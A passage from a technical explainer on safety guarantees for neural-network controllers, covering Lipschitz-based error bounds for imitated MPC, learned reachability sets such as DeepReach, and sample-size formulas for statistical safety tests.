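K₁ is harder to establish because it describes the solution of an optimization problem. In their main example, the researchers estimated it by making small changes to the state at 10,000 points and taking the largest value they found. The controller may react more strongly somewhere between these points. If the true K₁ is larger than the estimate, the training points are too far apart and the proof does not hold.

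The controller's command may also jump. For example, a car approaching an obstacle may steer left if it is slightly left of centre and right if it is slightly right of centre. No finite K₁ holds across such a jump, so the theorem requires x and x\* to lie in the same region of smooth behaviour. Alsmeier and colleagues point out that a dense set of training points does not ensure this, because the regions can have any shape.

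A large jump would usually show up in training. If the controller's command goes from −1 to 1 between two neighbouring training points, a network with a small K₂ can't match both, and ε_D will be too large. But a region narrow enough to fit between the training points can go unnoticed.

The condition may not apply to a state exactly on the border between two regions. The researchers assume that these borders have zero volume and that random disturbances act on the machine, so the probability that it lands on a border is zero. Their guarantee therefore holds "almost surely", meaning with probability 1, but only if every state off the borders has a suitable training point.

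### Results for a reactor with four concentrations

Alsmeier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated reactor whose state consists of the concentrations of four substances. The controller sets the concentration of one substance in the feed, between 1.0 and 1.5 moles per litre. They chose a tolerance of 0.05, or 10% of this range, and a limit of 0.01 on ε_D. With K₁ = 3.15 and K₂ = 3.5, every feasible state needs a training point within (0.05 − 0.01)/(3.15 + 3.5), or about 0.006. Meeting this requirement took about 6.4 million points.

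The trained network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, and its largest error on the training points was 0.0014. The researchers ran it from 100 new starting states for 160 steps each. The reactor stayed within its limits throughout, and the largest error in these 16,000 steps was 0.00086, about 1/58 of the tolerance. The network took 0.59 milliseconds to compute each command, compared with 20.73 milliseconds for the MPC.

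The gap between the tolerance and the observed error restricts the controller. By the last tightened step of the reactor's ten-step plan, the controller has lost about 25% of each concentration's range. With a proven tolerance of 0.001, still slightly above the largest observed error, the loss would have been about 7%, most of it due to other disturbances. Proving that tolerance would require far more training points and a smaller ε_D, because the proof assumes that the controller and the network always change as fast as K₁ and K₂ allow, and in opposite directions.

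### The number of training points

The number of training points required for a small tolerance is easiest to see on a regular grid. Suppose the network has four inputs between 0 and 1, K₁ + K₂ is 10 and ε_D is 0.02. For a tolerance of 0.1, every state must be within (0.1 − 0.02)/10 = 0.008 of a training point. If distance means the largest difference in any one input, each point covers an interval of 0.016 along each input, so the grid needs 63 values per input, or 63⁴ points. The last column of the table gives the time a single computer would need at 20.73 milliseconds per point, the speed of the MPC for the four-substance reactor.

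| Tolerance η | Largest permitted distance | Values per input | Training points | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.003 | 167 | 778 million | 187 days |
| 0.1 | 0.008 | 63 | 15.8 million | 91 hours |
| 0.2 | 0.018 | 28 | 615,000 | 3.5 hours |

Doubling the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the number of points by a factor of about 26. The permitted distance more than doubles because ε_D takes up a fixed part of the tolerance, and the effect multiplies over four inputs. The larger tolerance saves almost 90 hours of computation but doubles the margins in the controller's plan.

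The number of points required also depends on how we measure distance. With ordinary straight-line distance, each point covers less of the space diagonally, so the same permitted distances require 244 million points for a tolerance of 0.1 and 9.8 million for 0.2. The Lipschitz constants also depend on the distance measure, so an engineer has to use the same measure throughout.

With eleven inputs, as on the robot arm, 63 values per input would give about 6 × 10¹⁹ points. Test trajectories don't have this problem, and neither do the calibration samples for the braking-distance network. A smaller K₂ would help somewhat. In earlier work, *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025) also trained the network on how the optimal command changes with the state. This lowered the network's Lipschitz constant, so the training points could be further apart.

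The sample points can also be denser where the controller is harder to imitate. *Automatic nonlinear MPC approximation with closed-loop guarantees* (Tokmak, Fiedler and colleagues, 2023) replaces the network with a function that passes exactly through the sampled commands. The algorithm divides the state space into smaller and smaller boxes until the calculated error limit in each is below the tolerance. For the reactor from the 2018 study, this took 9 hours on eight cores instead of about 500 hours on four, and the resulting controller computes each command in less than 50 microseconds.

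The error limit depends on a number that measures how complicated the trusted controller's behaviour is. Samples can't guarantee an upper limit on this number. Tokmak and colleagues extrapolate it from two sets of samples in each box and acknowledge that the estimate may sometimes be too low. The calculated error limit may then also be too low, and the algorithm could stop before the function is accurate enough.

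## A safe set estimated from samples and tested against a probabilistic requirement

For most machines, the safe set has no simple formula like the one for the following car, so engineers have to compute it numerically. The standard method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, gives each state a value, which is the smallest safety margin the system will have over a set period under the best possible control. Suppose two model cars collide when they come within 0.25 metres of each other. The margin is then their distance minus 0.25. A value of 0.1 means the best steering keeps them at least 0.35 metres apart, and a value of zero or less means no steering prevents a collision. The states with positive values therefore form the safe set, but only for the chosen period, which may be as short as a second.

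The calculation runs backwards from the end of the period, when the value equals the current margin. At each earlier moment, the value is the smaller of the current margin and the best value that any control can reach a moment later. The usual software does this at every point of a grid, which grows exponentially with the number of variables, as the grids for braking distance do. With 101 values per variable and four bytes per point, five variables need 42 gigabytes and nine need more than 4 million terabytes. *DeepReach* (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020) reports that grid methods work for up to about five variables, and that attempts at seven used grids so coarse that numerical errors quickly built up.

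### Learning the value function

DeepReach replaces the grid with a neural network that takes a state and a time and returns a value. It needs no examples of correct values. The training program draws random states and times and penalizes the network when its values violate the backward rule or differ from the margin at the end of the period. Training starts with the end of the period and gradually extends to earlier times.

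The exact form of the rule depends on how fast the value changes with time and with each state variable, so the network's slopes must be accurate too. A ReLU network's slopes jump from one linear region to the next, so Bansal and Tomlin replace the ReLUs with sine functions, which reduced the mean squared error roughly tenfold in their comparison.

They first tested the method on two vehicles, one chasing the other, a problem with three variables and a known solution. The error in the network's unsafe set was 0.43% by volume. Training took 16 hours for this problem and only 20 hours for one with nine variables, in which one of three vehicles tries to force a collision. Analyzing each pair of vehicles separately would miss some of the danger, because a vehicle that swerves away from the pursuer may hit the third one. In one simulation, the pursuer made the other two collide from a position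 that the pairwise analysis had classified as safe.

### How the safe set limits a controller

Bansal and Tomlin point out that the system can apply any control inside the safe set, provided that it switches at the boundary to the safety control, the one that raises the value fastest. The bounds L and U are therefore the machine's own limits inside the set, and both equal the safety control at the set's boundary.

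A controller that runs at intervals has to look ahead, so its range narrows gradually. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a wall 18 metres away. It can brake at 5 m/s², and its controller runs every half second. The car needs 10 metres to stop, so the value of its state is 8 metres. An engineer who doesn't fully trust the calculated value can require it to stay at or above a threshold δ instead of zero. The upper bound on the acceleration a is then the largest a for which

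18 − (5 + 0.125a) − (10 + 0.5a)²/10 ≥ δ.

The first bracket is the distance covered in half a second, and the last term is the stopping distance after that.

| Threshold δ | Upper bound (m/s²) | Bound width (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 2.52 | 7.52 |
| 1 m | 1.71 | 6.71 |
| 3 m | 0 | 5.00 |
| 5 m | −1.86 | 3.14 |
| 8 m | −5.00 | 0 |

If the target function holds the speed constant, thresholds of up to 3 metres cause no error. At 5 metres, every network has an error of at least 1.86 m/s². Removing any state from the safe set therefore also narrows the range of allowed outputs in the states next to it.

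### Shrinking the set until no sampled trajectory fails

A learned value can be positive in a state from which the system will crash. Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for this by raising the threshold:

1. Draw a batch of random states whose learned value is above δ. In the first round, draw from all states.
2. Simulate the system from each state under the network's safety control.
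3. If any trajectory fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and start again with a new batch.
4. Stop when a batch has no failures.

The procedure allowed a failure probability of 0.1% and drew 75,683 states per batch. It usually stopped after three or four rounds. Another million trajectories were then simulated for most of the systems to check the result.

| System | State variables | Safe volume lost | Failures per million |
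|---|---|---|---|
| Car avoiding an obstacle | 3 | 0% | 32 |
| Car reaching a target | 3 | 10% | Not reported |
| Three cars avoiding each other | 9 | 26% | 5 |
| Rocket reaching a landing zone | 6 | Not reported | 5 |

The failure rates are far below the permitted 1,000 per million. Lin and Bansal suggest that the 26% loss reflects a less accurate network in higher dimensions, but volume exaggerates the difference between this loss and the 10% loss. With nine variables, shortening each range by 3.3% removes 26% of the volume. With three, shortening each by 3.5% removes 10%.

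Lin and Bansal deliberately stopped training early in one experiment, which shows the effect of a bad network more clearly. The threshold rose to 0.37 metres, more than the collision distance of 0.25 metres. Most of the errors occurred when the car's heading was close to 180 degrees, but a single threshold removes states at every heading. Lin and Bansal then trained another network to predict how badly each state would fail, sorted the states into ten groups by this prediction, and found a threshold for each group. This increased the safe volume by 35%.

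### A test without failures

How many samples does such a test need? Suppose the true failure probability is greater than ε. A random trajectory then succeeds with a probability below 1 − ε, and N independent trajectories all succeed with a probability below (1 − ε)ᴺ. If this number is at most β, a system that breaks the requirement has at most a probability β of passing, so the confidence is 1 − β. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − ε), which is negative, gives

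N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

| Allowed failure probability | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 459 | 688 | 3,666 |
| 0.1% | 4,603 | 6,905 | 36,823 |
| 0.01% | 46,050 | 69,075 | 368,396 |

Testing for a failure probability ten times smaller requires ten times as many samples, but raising the confidence from 99% to near certainty requires only eight times as many. The required number of samples does not depend on the number of state variables, so the test works even when there are too many of them for a grid.

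The Hoeffding bound used for the reactor network needs 26,492 samples to support a claim that this test supports with 459. Lin and Bansal also used more samples than necessary, because they chose a confidence of 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ and a simpler formula, N ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1), which requires about twice as many samples as the exact one. At this confidence, the risk of at least one wrong pass in four rounds is at most 4 in 10¹⁶.

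### Allowing some failures

The test without failures often rejects good systems. If the true failure probability is 0.1%, ten times better than a requirement of 1%, a batch of 459 will still contain a failure 37% of the time. The engineer can avoid this by drawing more samples and allowing up to k failures. A system whose failure probability is exactly ε has at most k failures with probability

Σ C(N, i) · εⁱ · (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to k,

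where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the N trajectories fail. A worse system is even less likely to have so few. The test therefore has confidence 1 − β if the sum is at most β. With k = 0, only (1 − ε)ᴺ remains. For a requirement of 1% at 99% confidence, the numbers are as follows.

| Failures allowed | Samples needed | Highest failure rate that passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 459 | 0% |
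| 1 | 662 | 0.15% |
| 2 | 838 | 0.24% |
| 5 | 1,307 | 0.38% |
| 10 | 2,010 | 0.50% |

The system with a failure probability of 0.1% would almost never fail the test in the last row. The engineer must choose the row before looking at the results. For the reactor network, which failed on 45 of 34,980 trajectories, the binomial test guarantees a success probability of about 99.82% instead of 99.00%.

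*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses the formula in the other direction. It takes a learned safe set as it is, counts the failures in a large sample and calculates the smallest ε that the count supports. For the three cars, the largest set without a sampled failure had a volume of 0.56, presumably as a fraction of all states considered, and a guaranteed safe share of 99.999%. Accepting some sampled failures raised the volume to 0.81 and lowered the guarantee to 99.974%. The safe set grew by 45%, but the permitted failure probability became 26 times as large.

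In one example, 731 of 3,684,118 trajectories failed, which guarantees a safe share of at least 99.979% with 90% confidence. Raising the confidence to 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ would lower the guaranteed share only to about 99.973%.

More simulation affects the two checks differently. Under the first check, a larger batch exposes rarer failures, so the set shrinks as the guarantee gets stronger. Under the binomial test, a larger sample brings the guaranteed failure probability closer to the observed rate, so the engineer can accept a larger set for the same requirement until the observed rate itself is too high.

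Getting past that point requires a better network. Lin and Bansal retrained theirs on the margins from simulated trajectories, penalizing overestimates much more than underestimates. For a requirement of 99.99%, retraining increased the safe volume by 2.3% for the three cars and by 9.6% for the rocket. In a harder version of the landing task with no-go zones, no part of the original set met the requirement, but the retrained network gave a set of volume 0.19.

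### Scenario optimisation and conformal prediction

A simulation returns a margin as well as a pass or a fail, and two statistical methods use that margin. One of them, scenario optimisation, solves an optimisation problem for a random sample of its constraints and bounds the probability that the solution violates a new constraint. Here, the problem is to find the largest number g such that every sampled trajectory has a margin of at least g, so the solution is the smallest margin in the sample. If that is 0.12 metres among 459 trajectories, the engineer can claim with 99% confidence that at least 99% of new trajectories keep a margin of 0.12 metres or more.

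The sample size is the same as in the test without failures. Let q be the margin that 1% of all trajectories fall below. The claim is wrong only if the smallest sampled margin, and therefore all 459, are above q, which has probability at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹. The engineer may also discard the k worst trajectories and use the margin of the next worst. The claim is then wrong only if at most k samples are below q, and the binomial sum bounds the probability of this.

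Conformal prediction uses the rank of a future trajectory among the tested ones. If 99 test trajectories and one future trajectory come from the same distribution, each of the 100 is equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the future one has a 1% chance of being worse than all 99 tests. But that 1% is an average over all possible test batches. A system with a 1% failure rate has a 37% chance of passing all 99 tests, so passing them gives only 63% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%. An engineer who reads "99% coverage" in a report on conformal prediction has to check whether it refers to the average, which takes 99 samples, or to a limit held with 99% confidence, which takes 459.

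Lin and Bansal connect the two claims by describing the safe share of the set, given k failures among N samples, as a beta distribution with parameters N − k and k + 1. Its mean, (N − k)/(N + 1), gives the average claim. Under this distribution, the safe share exceeds the limit from the binomial test with probability 1 − β. Lin and Bansal also prove that the usual form of conformal prediction is a special case of scenario optimisation.

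### What a passed test covers

As with the shifted braking-distance network, passing the test applies only to the distribution the samples came from. Lin and Bansal sample uniformly from the learned set, so ε limits the unsafe share of the set's volume. The share of unsafe situations in operation can be larger. If no group of states is more than c times as likely in operation as in the test, the probability of failure in operation is at most cε. If no such c is known, the test gives no guarantee for operation.

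A safety layer makes this problem worse because it intervenes at the edge of the set. Suppose 0.1% of the set's volume is unsafe, and all of it lies in a boundary shell that makes up 1% of the volume. A tenth of the shell is then unsafe, and the shell is where the safety control takes over. A better test would run the controller and the layer together from realistic starting states and count the runs that fail.

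Discarding abnormal samples also changes the distribution. In *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Driving Systems Based on Model Learning* (2022), Li, Qin and colleagues trained a network to predict how close a simulated self-driving car comes to other road users. They used scenario optimisation to set a limit on the prediction error that holds for 99% of situations, with 99.9% confidence. In a scenario where another car runs a red light, they discarded 26 of 3,000 runs as abnormal because the self-driving car stopped on the road for no reason. This reduced the error limit from 12.0 to 2.7, but the new limit applies only to the car without this fault. The discarded runs make up 0.9% of the total, almost as much as the 1% of situations that the limit may miss.

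The samples must also be new. A network retrained on failed trajectories can learn to avoid those failures and still be wrong close to them, so testing it on the same trajectories would not show that it meets the requirement. However, the engineer can choose a single threshold from the test samples without drawing new ones, as the argument about the smallest margin shows.

The remaining failures may also be concentrated in one kind of situation, as they were around one heading for the poorly trained car. An engineer can check for this by dividing the states into ten groups and testing each separately. Keeping the combined risk of a wrong pass at 1%, with a failure limit of 0.1%, takes 6,905 samples per group, or 69,050 in all, compared with 4,603 for a single test.

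All of this concerns simulated trajectories, which follow the model of motion. Lin and Bansal leave worst-case disturbances to future work, and random sampling would be a poor way to find them, as the airship study showed.

### From one step to a whole run

A failure probability means little without a unit of exposure, such as a step or a run. If a controller fails on 0.1% of steps and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one failure in a 1,000-step run is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the steps are not independent, the probability can be anywhere from 0.1%, when failing runs fail at every step, to 100%, when every run has exactly one failure.

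To limit the failure probability of a 1,000-step run to 1%, an engineer who tests single steps must show that each step fails with a probability of about 1 in 100,000. At 99% confidence, this takes 458,211 steps without a failure, and the conclusion still depends on the steps being independent. Testing 459 whole runs takes 459,000 steps, which is almost the same number, and requires only the runs to be independent. The steps within a run may depend on each other in any way. Whole runs are therefore the better unit to test whenever the simulator can produce them. Lin and Bansal sample whole trajectories, but each trajectory lasts only as long as the period for which the network learned its values, and a system that operates for an hour passes through many such periods.

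### Very rare failures

Showing with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is below ε takes about 4.6/ε samples, none of which may fail. Testing for a limit of one failure in a million runs takes 4.6 million runs, and one in a billion takes 4.6 billion. A computer that simulates 1,000 runs per second would finish the larger test in 53 days. With a detailed traffic simulator that takes a minute per run, the same test would take a single computer almost 9,000 years.

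Engineers can reduce the number of samples they need by testing dangerous situations separately. Suppose a drone can crash only in a gust so strong that it occurs in one flight in a million. If 459 simulated flights with such a gust end safely, the probability of a crash given the gust is at most 1%, with 99% confidence, so the overall probability is at most one in 100 million. Testing this overall bound directly would take about 460 million flights. The smaller test works only if the gust is as rare as assumed and nothing else causes a crash, and the 459 flights test neither assumption. For systems with few state variables, engineers can avoid sampling by calculating the probability cell by cell, as for the collision-avoidance networks.

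### Testing a backup plan at every step

Sampling can also take place while the robot runs. The method in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Statistical Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, Li and Xu, 2021) checks each action of a learned controller before the robot takes it, instead of computing a safe set for the whole state space. It runs K simulations of the action followed by up to 100 steps of a backup controller, with random disturbances. If the backup brings the robot safely to rest in every simulation, the robot carries out the learned action. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

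The backup has two parts. A learned recovery controller steers the robot towards a state where it can remain safely, such as a car being parked or a pole being upright. Close to that state, a simple linear controller takes over, which provably keeps the robot there despite the disturbances. The recovery controller needs no proof because it is tested in the simulations.

The number of samples per step, K, comes from the formula for a test without failures. Bastani and colleagues used 59 samples, which corresponds to a failure probability of at most 5% at 95% confidence. The paper prints 0.95 for both the failure probability and the risk of a wrong result, but 59 samples fit a value of 0.05 for both. The next table applies the formula to their timing results for a cart that balances a pole. The earlier method estimates the whole range of states the robot could reach, so the number of samples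 it needs grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed failure probability.

| Failure probability and risk of a wrong result | Samples per step | Time per step | Time with the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 | 0.15 s | 12 s |
| 5% | 59 | 0.39 s | 57 s |
| 1% | 459 | 3.03 s | 1,958 s |

Even the fastest setting is slow for a balancing pole, and at 1% the pole could fall before the check finished. The samples are independent, so they could be split across several processors.

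This method starts every simulation from the robot's actual state, so it avoids the main weakness of testing a safe set in advance, which is having to guess which states will occur. Only the distribution of disturbances has to be right, but the computation has to run in real time.

The guarantee applies to each step separately, so a limit of 5% per step would permit an almost certain failure over 200 steps. Bastani and colleagues prove that the method can keep the total failure probability below a limit over an unlimited number of steps if the probability permitted at step t shrinks in proportion to 1/(t + 1)². With a total limit of 5%, the first step needs 114 samples and the hundredth needs about 4.2 million. The researchers therefore expect practical systems to use a constant per-step probability and accept the weaker guarantee.

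In the experiments, the shield kept the cart and a simulated bicycle safe in all 100 test runs of each task, including tasks with more noise or larger obstacles that made the learned controller very unsafe on its own. By the formula, 100 runs without a failure support a safety level of only 97% at 95% confidence. But in about half of the runs on the original bicycle task, the backup took over and the bicycle made no further progress, probably because an obstacle was in its way.

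### Estimating the permitted controls by regression

A clipping layer needs the whole permitted range of actions, whereas the shield only accepts or rejects one action. *Statistical Learning for Probability-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Balata, Ludkovski and colleagues, 2019) estimates this range from simulations. Its example is a microgrid, a small electricity network with renewable sources, a battery and a diesel generator. The operator wants to burn little fuel while keeping the probability of a blackout in each time step below a limit, typically about 5%.

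More output from the generator makes a blackout less likely, so the permitted outputs are all those above some minimum, the lower bound L(x). Balata and colleagues simulate many combinations of state and output, record the blackouts and fit a smooth function for their probability, because finding L(x) separately for every state would take a very large number of simulations. Of the methods they compared, logistic regression and Gaussian process regression worked best.

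Suppose logistic regression estimates the odds of a blackout as exp(2(d − u)), where u is the generator's output and d the expected demand that the renewable sources don't cover, both in kilowatts. If the probability of a blackout can be at most 5%, the odds can be at most 1 to 19, so u must be at least d + ln(19)/2, or about d + 1.47. At d = 3, the lower bound is 4.48 kilowatts, rounded up. For a limit of 1%, it is 5.30.

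If the true odds of a blackout are twice the estimate, its probability at the bound is 9.5% instead of 5%. Such errors matter more than their average size suggests, because a controller that saves fuel will usually choose the lowest permitted output, even in states where the regression underestimates the risk and the bound is therefore too low.

The binomial test can check the fitted bound only if there is some slack between the blackout probability at the bound and the limit being tested. If both are 5%, the test will nearly always fail. An engineer could instead fit the bound for 1% and test it against 5%. With 181 new simulations and up to four blackouts allowed, a bound that really achieves 1% passes about 96% of the time, and a pass gives 95% confidence that the blackout probability is below 5%. At d = 3, this slack moves the bound by 0.82 kilowatts of generator output.

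### When samples of safe states give certainty

*A sampling-based approach to scalable constraint satisfaction in linear sampled-data systems* (Kaynama, Gillula and Tomlin, 2014) shows that a finite number of samples is enough for a safe set without any failure probability if the system has linear equations of motion and convex limits on states and controls. Suppose such a system can start safely from two states, each with its own plan of future commands. If it starts halfway between them and uses the average of the two plans, it follows the average of the two paths, which stays within the limits because they are convex. Every state between safe samples is therefore safe too.

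The algorithm starts from a known safe state, picks a random direction and searches along it for the last state with a safe plan. The safe set is the smallest convex shape that contains all the states found by these searches. Each search leaves a margin for rounding and for motion between commands. With too few samples, the set is smaller than necessary, but it never contains an unsafe state.

The difficulty again grows with the number of variables. Once there are many samples, halving the missing volume takes about twice as many with three variables, 16 times as many with nine and 45 times as many with twelve. Kaynama and colleagues applied the method to a flight-control problem with twelve variables. The method would not work for the cars and the rocket in the DeepReach studies, because their motion depends on the sine and cosine of their heading. It also would not work around an obstacle,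 because the limits on position would not be convex.
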